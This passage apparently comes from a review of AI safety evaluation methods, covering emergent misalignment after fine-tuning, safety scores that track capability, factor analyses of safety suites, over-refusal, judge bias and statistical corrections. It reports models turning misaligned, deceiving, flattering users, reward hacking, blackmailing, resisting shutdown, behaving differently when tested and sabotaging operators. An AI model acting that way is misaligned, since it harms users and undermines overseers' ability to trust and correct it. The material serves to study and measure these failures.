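In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that bad behaviour can spread to unrelated tasks too. After they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, it began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make quick money. They called this *emergent misalignment*. Most of the effect disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course, so insecure code alone can't explain it. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, reports the same effect from training on bad advice in a range of subjects, but not from good advice in the same subjects.

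One explanation is that the model infers what kind of character would write the examples, then acts like that character everywhere. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this explanation. Blocking a particular pattern of internal activity during fine-tuning prevented the broad misalignment, and adding the pattern to an untouched model produced it. Spreading the same amount of bad data over more subjects also made the misalignment worse.

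Misbehaviour caused by fine-tuning doesn't spread evenly across behaviours. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and flattery, with 3,202 items. They left out items on the same subject as the training data. For 12 datasets they also trained a control on the same prompts with good answers, and the controls showed almost no increase in misbehaviour. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment sometimes had very different profiles, so measuring one behaviour would not have been enough to predict the others.

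Minor features of the data can also change the result. OpenAI's researchers found that 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment from insecure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes a similarly quick recovery that was largely due to differences in response length. Once the good and bad examples had similar lengths, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

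The effect of a training experiment also depends on the model's earlier training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models given identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on which documents about their intended character they had been trained on beforehand. Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned two models to give bad medical advice, one of which had already been trained on beneficial traits with reinforcement learning. The model without that training lost about the same amount on a health test (0.35 points) and a general test of misalignment (0.36). The model with it lost 0.31 on the health test but only 0.08 on the general one. The beneficial traits may not explain the whole difference, because the model without them had also done less reinforcement learning of any kind.

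## How many things safety suites measure

Some safety benchmarks mostly reward knowledge and reasoning, so a developer can raise the scores just by building a more capable model. Before counting the kinds of safety in a suite, an evaluator has to check that its tests measure something other than capability.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how closely about twenty safety benchmarks correlate with general capability. The title refers to presenting gains in capability as progress on safety. They standardised the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and used each model's position on the first principal component, which captured 70.8% of the variation, as its capability score. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between this score and each safety benchmark, with every safety benchmark scored so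 that higher meant safer.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | understands long texts | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | gives the kind of answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | treats groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| Three jailbreak tests | resists prompts designed to defeat its safeguards | −0.28 to −0.43 |
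| MACHIAVELLI | avoids harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.46 to −0.53 |
| Sycophancy | doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP | lacks knowledge useful for making weapons | −0.81 to −0.88 |

The capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 0.675 on average, so the first four tests in the table were at least as closely correlated with capability as a typical capability benchmark. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of safety benchmarks are closely correlated with capability. That proportion depends on their list, which includes QuALITY and the science exam GPQA because researchers use both to study how people could supervise very strong models. Few people would otherwise call either a safety test.

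A safety property can be important even if its benchmark scores correlate highly with capability. Models that know more repeat fewer misconceptions, so a better TruthfulQA score is poor evidence that a developer did any safety work. Ren and colleagues wanted to prevent people from treating it as such evidence. Scores on the weapons benchmark are as predictable from capability as scores on ETHICS, but they get worse as capability rises. The benchmark therefore adds little to a ranking of models, but the decline is a warning that should not be hidden in an average.

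Sometimes the choice of formula decides whether a test looks like a capability test. *Calibration* is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. A common measure, the *Brier score*, averages the squared gap between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. For a model that always states confidence c and is right with probability p, it equals

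(p − c)² + p(1 − p).

Only the first term measures calibration. A model that has 60% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.24. A model that has 100% confidence in every answer and is right 90% of the time is overconfident, yet its score is better, at 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. Across the chat models, the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 0.96, while a measure based on the first term alone correlated at 0.20.

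Later studies found relations between safety and capability ranging from almost none to strong. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how inclined models are to act dangerously as agents, reports a correlation of about 0.10. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the most capable models in that study, was also one of the most inclined to act dangerously. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.72 between general good behaviour and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) across 19 models.

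The relation between safety and capability scores can also change with the models and the scoring rule, as Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *Safety, or Just Capability?*. They tested whether models avoided blackmail and leaking secrets in fictional scenarios. The rate at which they did so had a correlation of −0.44 with a combined score on two knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA, among 21 models from 2024 and 2025, and +0.07 among 19 models added later. The samples are too small to establish a real change.

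The scoring rule mattered on R-Judge, a benchmark that asks a model whether a stored record of an agent's actions is unsafe. Its usual score, *F1*, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are correct. F1 correlated with MMLU at 0.76. The share of harmless records that models recognised as harmless correlated with MMLU at only 0.16. F1 also has a serious flaw here. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" gets

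2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) = 0.69,

which beats five of the 21 models.

### Four different counts

Petrova and Burden found one general factor behind 37 behaviours. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, found three factors behind eight benchmarks. Jagadeesh and colleagues found only weak correlations between 33 evaluations of OpenAI's models, although their training experiments improved many safety scores at once. Wang, Han and colleagues found no factor that they considered reliable.

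| Study | Tests | Models | Share of the first factor or component | Factors kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrova and Burden | 37 behaviours | 24, from nine companies | 60.2% | 1 |
| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | 8 benchmarks | 134, from many companies | 47% | 3 |
| Jagadeesh and colleagues | 33 evaluations | 13, all from OpenAI | 28.2% | no count given |
| Wang, Han and colleagues | 3 safety benchmarks and 2 knowledge tests | 18, from eight organisations | 40.8% | 0 |

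The shares are not directly comparable. With only five tests, the first component would account for at least 20% of the variation even if the tests had nothing in common. For OpenAI's 33 evaluations and 13 models, random scores would give a share between 15.3% and 20.8%, so the 28.2% is more than chance would produce, but not by much.

Effective dimensionality (ED) gives a rough comparison of the two largest suites. In Petrova and Burden's results, the second component accounts for only 7.8% of the variation, which puts ED at about 2.6 for 37 behaviours. The first component in OpenAI's results limits the ED of its 33 evaluations to between 4 and 8.

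The evidence for three factors rather than two is mixed. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted an item response model to each benchmark, which gave each AI model eight ability scores, and then looked for factors underlying those scores. Two factors explained 69% of the variation and three explained 77%. Adding the third factor raised the fit index CFI from 0.88 to 0.97, above the usual threshold of 0.95. One version of parallel analysis supported three factors and another supported two. When they analysed 5,055 individual items directly, the two-factor model scored better on a criterion that penalises complexity. They treat "at least two" as the robust conclusion.

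The count of zero is also borderline. Wang, Han and colleagues found a first eigenvalue of about 2.04 using ranks, just below the parallel-analysis threshold of 2.18. With raw scores it was about 2.44, which would have passed. They make no claim about factors either way, which is sensible with five tests and 18 models.

### Refusing too little and refusing too much

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call the strongest factor in their analysis "refusal strictness." Three of its four benchmarks give models credit for refusing harmful requests. The fourth, OR-Bench-Hard, gives credit for answering 1,318 harmless requests that look harmful. Ability on two of the harm benchmarks, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, correlates at 0.89. Ability on each of these correlates negatively with ability on OR-Bench-Hard, at between −0.67 and −0.77.

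A suite can therefore cover all the subjects that Bennion and colleagues found among harm prompts, from hate to weapons, and still mostly measure how readily a model refuses. Adding more refusal tests also distorts the average. On five of the eight benchmarks, models score higher by refusing harmful requests. A model that refused everything would get 100% on those five and 0% on OR-Bench-Hard, for an average of 83% across the six.

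The average correlation among HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard is −0.18. It rises to 0.78 if an analyst reverses the OR-Bench-Hard scores, so that refusing raises a model's score on all three. The average of the three scores also becomes a more coherent measurement. Twenty-five well-chosen items reproduce its ranking of models with a correlation of 0.96, compared with 0.79 before the reversal. But this average measures strictness, and a stricter model isn't always safer or more useful. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend reporting the separate abilities and justifying the weights in any combined score.

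Scores on HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard predict each other fairly well, but an evaluator should keep both benchmarks, as Sha and Zhao advise for strongly negative correlations. Dropping SORRY-Bench loses little information about models like these, because HarmBench rewards almost the same behaviour. Without OR-Bench-Hard, the suite has no clear penalty for refusing harmless requests.

A correlation of −0.7 leaves about half of the variation in OR-Bench-Hard unexplained, so some models do better than others on both safety and over-refusal. Wang, Han and colleagues found no relation between over-refusal and safety on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks (the correlation was −0.01 across 17 models). But their evidence is weak, because nearly all the models refused at most 15% of the harmless prompts, which left little variation to explain. A trade-off is more likely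 to appear on OR-Bench-Hard, because its prompts were chosen for being hard to tell apart from harmful ones.

### The effect of the model sample

Much of the gap between Petrova and Burden's single factor and OpenAI's weak correlations could come from the choice of models. Petrova and Burden tested models of very different quality, from Mistral Large 3, which averaged 2.92 on a five-point scale, to Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which averaged 4.66. The behaviours they measured correlated at 0.54 on average. OpenAI's 13 models, from o3 to GPT-5.5, came from one company over a fairly short period, and the average correlation between evaluations was 0.107.

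A simple calculation shows how narrow OpenAI's range would have to be to explain the difference. In a one-factor model, a correlation of 0.54 means that 54% of the variation in a typical behaviour is general and 46% is specific to it. Suppose the general differences between OpenAI's models have only a tenth of the variance, while the specific ones are as large as before. The correlation then falls to

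0.054 / (0.054 + 0.46) = 0.11.

A tenth of the variance corresponds to about a third of the spread. That is plausible, because Petrova and Burden's scores for GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5.2 differ by only 0.25 points, while the full range of their scores is 1.74 points.

This also helps reconcile OpenAI's weak correlations with its training results. If OpenAI gives all its models similar safety training, the training can raise every score without creating differences between the models.

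Capability also accounts for part of the general factor. Its correlation of 0.72 with Petrova and Burden's factor means that it explains about 52% of the factor's variation. If capability affects the behaviours only through that factor, the average correlation between behaviours would fall from 0.54 to about 0.36 among equally capable models. Jagadeesh and colleagues used results on science, mathematics and programming tests to remove the effect of capability from their own scores. The average correlation fell from 0.107 to 0.063, but the first component's share stayed almost the same, at 28.8%, so something other than capability connects some of OpenAI's evaluations.

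Petrova and Burden acknowledge that the factor could arise because developers apply similar training to all the behaviours. Companies that invest in honesty probably also invest in privacy and in resisting manipulation, so those scores would rise together even if each one needed separate work. Wang, Han and colleagues found large differences between companies after adjusting for capability. The company accounted for about a third of the variation in ranks for avoiding blackmail and leaks, and over half for resisting jailbreaks. They warn that this doesn't show the companies' choices caused the differences.

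Small samples can also produce spurious correlations. With their first seven models, Wang, Han and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between recognising harmless records on R-Judge and refusing harmful tasks on AgentHarm, which looked like a trade-off between good judgment and caution. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. The standard error with seven models is about 0.41, so a large value is unsurprising. When they drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the samples gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. The 18-model result isn't stable either, since leaving out one company's models at a time gives correlations from −0.22 to +0.39.

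*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) found a similar lack of agreement between four benchmarks' rankings of 12 models. Wang, Han and colleagues also used three of these benchmarks. The paper measured agreement with *Kendall's W*, which is 1 if all the benchmarks rank the models identically and averages 0.25 for four unrelated rankings. The result was 0.10, equivalent to an average rank correlation of about −0.2, which chance could easily produce with 12 models.

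### What the items ask a model to do

The agent benchmarks also disagree because they test different things. R-Judge has the model review someone else's actions for danger. AgentHarm gives it a harmful task, and InjecAgent gives it a legitimate task but hides malicious instructions in the material it reads. A model could recognise danger in someone else's actions and still follow an injected instruction itself. Random error in the choice of items is unlikely to explain the disagreement, since two halves of each of these three benchmarks ranked the models almost identically.

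AgentHarm scores how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so a model that tries and fails counts as safe. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the weakest models in the sample, had the best AgentHarm safety score (0.89) and the worst score for recognising harmless records on R-Judge (0.04). Its apparent safety may be partly incompetence. A more capable model equally willing to do harm would score worse on AgentHarm, so differences in capability could hide a shared tendency that the two benchmarks would otherwise reveal.

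Benchmark scores correlate more strongly when the benchmarks test nearly the same behaviour. Wang, Han and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between safety on AgentHarm and resistance to jailbreaks on StrongREJECT, after adjusting for knowledge. Both tests measure whether a model helps with harmful requests. The correlation between AgentHarm safety and avoiding blackmail and leaks was only 0.13.

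Even tests with the same label can give different results. Among OpenAI's models, two tests of *sycophancy* (telling users what they want to hear) correlated strongly, but two tests of *reward hacking* (exploiting flaws in how work is scored) did not. Jagadeesh and colleagues also predicted each evaluation's results from the first component of all the others. The average correlation between prediction and result was 0.288, so the common component helps predict results on an unseen test but leaves most of the differences unexplained.

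### When the scoring method creates the factor

Method variance, the correlation that comes from a shared format or judge, could explain some of the factors themselves. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used the scoring method that each benchmark's makers prescribed. Their list of benchmarks can be rearranged by factor:

| Factor | Benchmark | Stated purpose | Scoring method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench | refusing harm | language model |
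| Refusal strictness | SORRY-Bench | refusing harm | fine-tuned language model |
| Refusal strictness | AHB | refusing harm | language model |
| Refusal strictness (reversed) | OR-Bench-Hard | answering harmless requests | language model |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench | refusing harm | text matching |
| Contextual harm | Health-ORSC | handling harm in context | text matching |
| Truthfulness | Do-Not-Answer | refusing harm | classifier |
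| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | truthfulness | text similarity model |

The benchmarks group into factors more by scoring method than by stated purpose. Of the five that test whether a model refuses harmful requests, the three that use a language model as judge share a factor, while AdvBench shares one with the only other benchmark that uses text matching. Do-Not-Answer shares a factor with TruthfulQA, although refusing dangerous requests has little obvious connection with avoiding misconceptions. Neither uses a general language model as judge, but their scoring methods also differ from each other.

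Differences in phrasing between models could plausibly make AdvBench and Health-ORSC correlate, because text matching usually looks for stock phrases such as "I cannot". A model that politely changes the subject would fail on both benchmarks, even if a person would say that it had refused.

If someone divided eight benchmarks at random into groups of four, two and two, the two text-matched benchmarks would form a pair one time in 14, and all three groups would match those in the table one time in 210. These odds overstate the evidence, because the pattern is visible only after the factors are known and the scoring methods could have been grouped differently. Scoring also can't be the whole explanation. Refusal strictness and contextual harm correlate at 0.65 despite their different scoring methods, and OR-Bench-Hard runs in the opposite direction from the other benchmarks with language-model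 judges because of the content of its prompts.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that judges are imperfect and that their factor names summarise patterns without necessarily being valid constructs, but they don't connect the factors to the scoring methods. Since they already have the models' responses, they could test the connection without running the models again. They could score AdvBench with a language model and HarmBench with text matching, then see whether the benchmarks change groups. This would be a small version of the grid of traits and methods that Campbell and Fiske recommended.

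A related concern applies to Petrova and Burden's study, in which one model, Claude Opus 4.5, judged all 904 scenarios. If it tends to give higher marks to careful, well-organised writing, models that write that way could score higher on honesty, privacy and everything else. Campbell and Fiske discussed teacher ratings that had the same problem.

Petrova and Burden did check the judge. Its scores correlated at 0.84 with the average human rating on 50 conversations, and at 0.77 and 0.72 with the scores of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on about 450. It also didn't favour Claude models more than the other two judges did. These checks make gross bias unlikely, but they don't show that the judge distinguished between the 37 behaviours. People and the judge agreed very little on which specific failures had occurred (0.11, where 1 is perfect agreement). They often reached similar verdicts for different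 reasons, as one would expect if an overall impression influenced the scores. A better check would be to have a different judge score each behaviour and see how far the correlations between behaviours fall.

They also cite a high internal consistency, a *Cronbach's alpha* of 0.978, as evidence of a common construct. This number depends heavily on how many behaviours there are. For k behaviours with average correlation r, it is

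α = kr / [1 + (k − 1)r].

With 37 behaviours and an average correlation of 0.54, alpha is 0.98. With the same number of behaviours, even OpenAI's average correlation of 0.107 would give an alpha of 0.82, which many researchers would accept as good. Alpha therefore adds almost no information beyond the correlations, and a shared judge would also raise it.

In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) measured how much the models used to run a safety test affect its scores. In their tool, one AI model (the auditor) questions the target model, and another (the judge) assesses the conversation. They varied all three on a set of Norwegian scenarios and estimated the share of variation that each explained after accounting for the other two. The target explained 0.52, the auditor 0.28 and the judge 0.25. These shares have different denominators, so they don't have to add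 up to 1.

A judge or auditor can create a factor only if it treats some models differently from others, because being equally harsh on every model doesn't affect correlations. Gautam and colleagues suggest that reliable judges differ mostly in how high they score overall, while changing the auditor changes how models compare. A suite that uses the same auditor throughout may therefore have more method variance than one that shares only a judge.

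The results of the four studies fit this explanation. The strongest general factor appeared when one model judged everything, and no reliable factor appeared when the benchmarks used different kinds of scoring. But the studies also differ in their models and behaviours, so comparing them can't isolate the judge's effect. In one case, the judge made little difference. AgentHarm and the jailbreak test both used OpenAI graders, but their correlation fell only from 0.72 to 0.67 when Wang, Han and colleagues instead scored AgentHarm with a refusal rate from a Gemini judge.

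A model could score well on several safety tests because it recognises that it is being tested. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that such a model could change its behaviour selectively and still get a plausible overall score.

### Failures that a general factor can miss

Petrova and Burden suggest that evaluators might use a few well-chosen behaviours as proxies for general alignment, and that a model's general score might predict its behaviour in untested situations. This could work for behaviours that vary with the factor, but *self-preservation*, their label for how a model responds to the prospect of shutdown or modification, does not vary with it. In one scenario, a user asks the model whether it would want people to remove a switch that can turn it off instantly, and the model gets full marks for supporting the switch.

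Self-preservation had a loading of −0.113 on the general factor, so the two share only about 1% of their variation. Petrova and Burden interpret the negative sign as a possible tension between pursuing goals and accepting shutdown, but a correlation from 24 models has a standard error of about 0.2, which is too large to support that interpretation. It is safer to conclude that the general score gave almost no information about this behaviour. A model two standard deviations above average on the general factor would be expected to score only 0.23 standard deviations below average on self-preservation, and nearly the full range of outcomes would still be possible.

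A high loading doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. Protecting sensitive data had a loading of 0.81, which means that better models protected data better, but many of them still did it badly. The average score was only 2.56 out of 5. GPT-4o scored 1.67 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 1.56, although both were near the middle of the overall ranking.

Factor analysis leaves out some failures, because an item on which all models score the same has no correlation with other items. Petrova and Burden left out 27 such scenarios, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also removed such items. The factors would be the same if the suites had never included these items.

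Averages also hide rare failures. A model with a perfect score on 903 of the 904 scenarios and the lowest possible score on the last would average 4.996. If the model sabotaged its operator's work in that last scenario, the average would be almost useless for deciding whether to release the model. Gautam and colleagues therefore report the rate of the most severe failures separately from the average. That rate can include only failures that the scenarios give a model the chance to commit, so a suite still needs scenarios for each serious failure that a safety claim is meant to rule out.

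## How overlap distorts rankings and safety claims, and how to correct it

Overlap distorts results when evaluators average scores, count wins or calculate error bars as if every test were separate. Each calculation needs its own correction. Evaluators can also drop some overlapping tests, but there are good reasons to keep them.

### Averages that count one skill twice

Weighting every test equally biases the average toward skills with more tests. In the four-model example, model C averages 70 and model D averages 60 on Python and translation alone. Adding the Java test leaves them tied at 68.3. If someone then adds a third programming test with the same scores as Java, D leads 72.5 to 67.5, although neither model has changed.

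Navasardyan and Davtyan measured this effect on their 12 benchmarks of spatial and robotic reasoning, which include two pairs of near-duplicates. One pair (RefSpatial-Bench and Where2Place) tests pointing to a place in an image, and the other (EmbSpatial and CV-Bench) tests understanding of things like relative position and depth. When they replaced each pair with its average and ranked the 51 models again, 22 models moved three or more places. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model built for robots, fell eight places, while GPT-4o, which is relatively weak at pointing, rose nine.

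When raw scores are averaged, the ranking depends on the spread of each benchmark's scores as well as the number of tests. The two pointing benchmarks have standard deviations of 18 and 20 points, while CV-Bench has one of 6. Scoring one standard deviation above the mean on either pointing benchmark therefore raises a model's average about three times as much as doing so on CV-Bench.

On the Open LLM Leaderboard, BBH and MMLU-Pro rank models almost identically, so whatever they both measure gets a third of the weight. Removing MMLU-Pro hardly changes the suite's effective dimensionality (ED), but Sha and Zhao found that it moves the leading model to fourth place. It also shifts 1,477 of the 4,576 models by more than 100 places. Many models have nearly the same average, so small differences between two similar tests can change the models' order.

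Sha and Zhao also drew 10,000 random sets of weights for the six benchmarks, with every possible set equally likely. The leader changed in 38% of trials, and 23 models came first at least once. The leader changed in 12% of trials when they kept the weights close to equal and in 63% when they allowed very unequal weights.

The leader changes because the six tests partly disagree, and the weights determine which disagreements matter most. Overlap alone can't explain this instability, since the same model would lead under any weights if all six tests were exact duplicates. But overlap makes the problem worse, because including several tests of the same skill implicitly gives that skill more weight.

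### How well one average can track two tests

There is a limit to how closely a combined score can follow two tests that disagree. Put both tests on a common scale and picture each as an arrow, with the correlation r between them equal to the cosine of the angle θ between the arrows. Any weighted average with positive weights is an arrow somewhere between the two, so its angles with them add up to θ. Turning it towards one test turns it away from the other. The best compromise is therefore halfway, at an angle of θ/2 from each, and its correlation with each test is

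cos(θ/2) = √[(1 + cos θ)/2] = √[(1 + r)/2].

BBH and MMLU-Pro correlate at 0.96, so the ceiling is 0.99 and their average keeps almost all the information in both. For two unrelated tests, the ceiling is 0.71. Among the 188 models for which MATH and MuSR correlate at −0.64, no average of the two can correlate above 0.42 with both. (These figures are approximate because Sha and Zhao put rank correlations into a formula for ordinary correlations.) Across the full leaderboard, MATH and MuSR correlate at about 0.5, so the ceiling is 0.87.

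The limit falls as an evaluator adds unrelated tests. An equal average of k unrelated tests correlates with each of them at 1/√k, which is 0.41 for six tests. A model with a high average can therefore have a mediocre result on any one test. The leader of the Open LLM Leaderboard ranked only 441st on MATH. That is still in the top tenth, but the model is a poor choice for someone who mainly needs mathematics.

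### Weighting groups and reporting a profile

The simplest correction is to average the benchmarks within each group, then average the groups. If BBH and MMLU-Pro form one group and the other four benchmarks stand alone, BBH and MMLU-Pro each get 10% of the weight and the others each get 20%. Adding a third benchmark like BBH would leave the weight of the other groups unchanged.

An evaluator should set the groups before seeing a new model's scores, since a developer could otherwise pick the grouping that favours its model. Navasardyan and Davtyan don't present their merged ranking as the correct one, because merging is a choice. The weights of the groups also depend on what the buyer or regulator cares about, so they can't be determined from correlations alone.

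Scores need a common scale before they can be averaged, so evaluators usually express each as a number of standard deviations above the mean. Adding models changes the means and standard deviations, which can reverse the order of two models whose results stayed the same. Wang tested 200 random sets of 12 strong models and found at least one such reversal in 98% of them. Evaluators can prevent this by calculating the means and standard deviations once, from a fixed set of reference models.

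Publishing the score for each group as a *profile* lets readers apply their own weights. It also shows when the weights don't affect which model ranks first, because a model that leads in every group will lead under any positive weights. For safety, a profile is close to essential, because an average lets good results on fraud offset bad results on weapons. An attacker can exploit the weakness on weapons however well the model does on fraud.

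Differences at the top of a ranking call for particular caution. Wang took the 148 models in the stronger half of the 12-benchmark data and randomly split the benchmarks into two sets of six, repeating the split 500 times. In 92% of trials, the model that led on one set did not lead on the other, and on average 2.83 of the top five models differed between the sets.

The 92% figure overstates the problem, because any of 147 rivals can displace the leader. The two halves shared an average of 2.17 of their top five models, compared with 0.17 if their rankings were unrelated. Selecting the stronger half of the models also lowers the correlations between tests. A fairer measure is how often the top two models on one half swap order on the other, which happened in 45% of trials. That is close to chance, so a suite like this can identify a group of strong models but can't reliably pick the best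 one. Wang recommends reporting such a group instead of a single winner.

### What nineteen wins are worth

Suppose two models are equally good overall, and each is equally likely to be ahead on any given skill. If nineteen tests measure nineteen unrelated skills, the chance that the first model wins all of them is 1/2¹⁹, or about 1 in 500,000. If they measure only two unrelated skills, the chance is 1 in 4.

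Most suites lie between these extremes. Suppose every pair of the nineteen tests correlates at 0.5. We can write the first model's lead on each test as s − c, where each test has its own s, all the tests share one c, and these twenty quantities are drawn independently from the same bell curve. The model wins every test only if c is the smallest of the twenty, which has a 1 in 20 chance.

| How the nineteen tests are related | Chance that one of two equal models wins all nineteen |
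|---|---|
| Unrelated | 1 in 524,288 |
| Every pair correlates at 0.5 | 1 in 20 |
| Every pair correlates at 0.73 | about 1 in 7 |
| Two sets of exact duplicates | 1 in 4 |
| All exact duplicates | 1 in 2 |

Gemini 3 Pro won nineteen of the twenty tests in its table. If the tests were unrelated, a model no better overall than its rival would have about a 1 in 50,000 chance of winning at least nineteen. But Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, and at that level nineteen wins are unremarkable for such a model.

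If a model wins nineteen duplicate tests, each with its own items, it is very probably better at the one skill they share, because random errors are unlikely to favour the same model nineteen times. It is a mistake to treat those wins as evidence that the model is better at nineteen skills. Reporting wins by group of duplicate tests avoids this mistake, and reporting the margins shows which wins are too small to matter.

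The same mistake is more dangerous when a developer lists the safety tests that a model has passed. Suppose each of two tests misses 10% of unsafe models. If their misses are independent, only 1% of unsafe models pass both. If the misses correlate at ρ, the share is

0.1² + ρ × 0.1 × 0.9,

which is 5.5% for ρ = 0.5. Two tests that use the same kind of prompt and the same judge may well miss the same models. An evaluator could measure this by running both tests on models that someone has deliberately trained to misbehave, and counting how many pass both.

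### Error bars when items come in groups

Overlap between items also makes a single score look more precise than it is. The usual standard error for a model that gets a share p of n items right is √[p(1 − p)/n], which assumes that the items are independent. But reading tests often include several questions about one passage, and multilingual tests include the same question in several languages.

Suppose the items come in groups of m, and results within a group correlate at ρ. If each result has a variance of 1, the total for a group has a variance of m + m(m − 1)ρ, because each of the m items contributes 1 and each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs contributes ρ. Independent items would give m. The ratio of the two is the *design effect*,

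1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the number of independent items that would be equally informative. The standard error grows by a factor of the square root of the design effect.

Real groups differ in size, and some are more closely related than others. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends *clustered standard errors*, which allow for this. We can write his formula as

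SE = (1/n) √[Σ_c (Σ_i (s_ic − s̄))²],

where s_ic is the score on item i of group c and s̄ is the average score. The analyst subtracts the average from every score, adds up the results within each group, squares each group's total and adds the squares. The last steps are to take the square root and divide by n. For example, suppose a model answers both questions about two passages correctly and both questions about two other passages wrongly. The group totals are 1, 1, −1 and −1, so the standard error is √4/8 = 0.25. The usual formula gives 0.18 for eight items. It would give 0.25 for four items, which is right because the second question about each passage added no information.

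Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic's models on three benchmarks. The last column is the number of questions divided by the square of the ratio.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Clustered error ÷ usual error | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM (mathematics in ten languages) | 2,500 | 250 problems | 1.88 | about 710 |
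| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 1.10 | about 2,900 |

DROP has nearly three times as many questions as RACE-H but gives a less precise score by this measure, because it has more questions per passage and they are more closely related.

The correction can change whether a gap between two models is statistically significant. In Miller's example, which uses invented scores, one model gets 75.3% on MGSM and another gets 78.0%. With the usual standard errors of about 0.9 points each, the 2.7-point gap would be significant. Miller instead subtracts one model's score from the other's on every question and applies the clustered formula to the differences. Comparing models question by question generally makes the estimate more precise, because models tend to do badly on the same questions. Even so, the standard error of the gap is 1.7 points, so the gap could be due to chance.

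Many published comparisons leave out such corrections. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical standard errors are 40 to 60% too small, so the correct ones would be 1.7 to 2.5 times as large. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for these calculations, re-analyses a public comparison of several models. After correction, a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant.

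Clustered standard errors need a reasonable number of groups because each group's total counts as one observation. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against the standard formulas for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items, and tests a Bayesian model of the groups as an alternative.

The right way to group items also depends on the claim. To estimate how well an agent would do on more items from the software projects in SWE-bench Verified, an evaluator can treat the items as separate. To make a claim about software projects in general, the evaluator needs to group the items by project, and the error bar will be much wider.

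### No failures in a thousand prompts

Safety claims often rest on a model having no failures at all. If a model fails a share p of independent prompts, the chance that it passes n in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

For 1,000 independent prompts, the bound is 0.3%. But if the prompts consist of 50 groups of 20, each rewording one request, and failures within a group correlate at 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5. The 1,000 prompts then give about as much information as 95 independent ones, and the bound rises to about 3%.

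| Correlation within groups | Design effect | Equivalent independent prompts | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 345 | 0.9% |
| 0.5 | 10.5 | 95 | 3.1% |
| 1 | 20 | 50 | 5.8% |

These bounds are cautious, because the design effect allows for nearly the worst pattern of failures with a given correlation. If the groups' failure rates instead follow a beta distribution, a common assumption for grouped data, the bound for a correlation of 0.5 is about 1.7%, which is still more than five times the bound for independent prompts.

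If a model has no failures, its results can't be used to estimate how its failures would correlate. All its scores are the same, so the clustered formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the failure rate were known exactly. The correlation has to be estimated from other models that sometimes fail, such as earlier versions of the same model. It may differ for the new model, so an evaluator should report the bound for a range of correlations.

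Adding more rewordings of the same requests adds little. With 200 versions of each of the 50 requests, the 10,000 prompts would be equivalent to only 99.5 independent ones at a correlation of 0.5, and adding more versions could never raise this above 100. A thousand unrelated requests with one version each would count as 1,000 independent prompts. An evaluator with a fixed budget should therefore use it for new requests, unless the aim is to find out whether rewording can defeat the model's safeguards.

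A pooled bound also gives little information about any one kind of request. If 20 of the 1,000 prompts concern poisons and the model passes them all, the upper bound on its failure rate for poisons is 14%, even if those 20 are independent. The bound covers only the kinds of prompts that the evaluator sampled, in the proportions sampled, so it doesn't apply to an attacker, who will keep looking for prompts that work.

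### Choosing a smaller suite

An evaluator who can't afford every test has to choose a subset. *Greedy selection* builds one step by step, always adding the test that contributes the most beyond the tests already chosen. Navasardyan and Davtyan defined the contribution of benchmark b to a chosen set S as

U(b | S) = g(b) × [1 − R²(b ~ S)].

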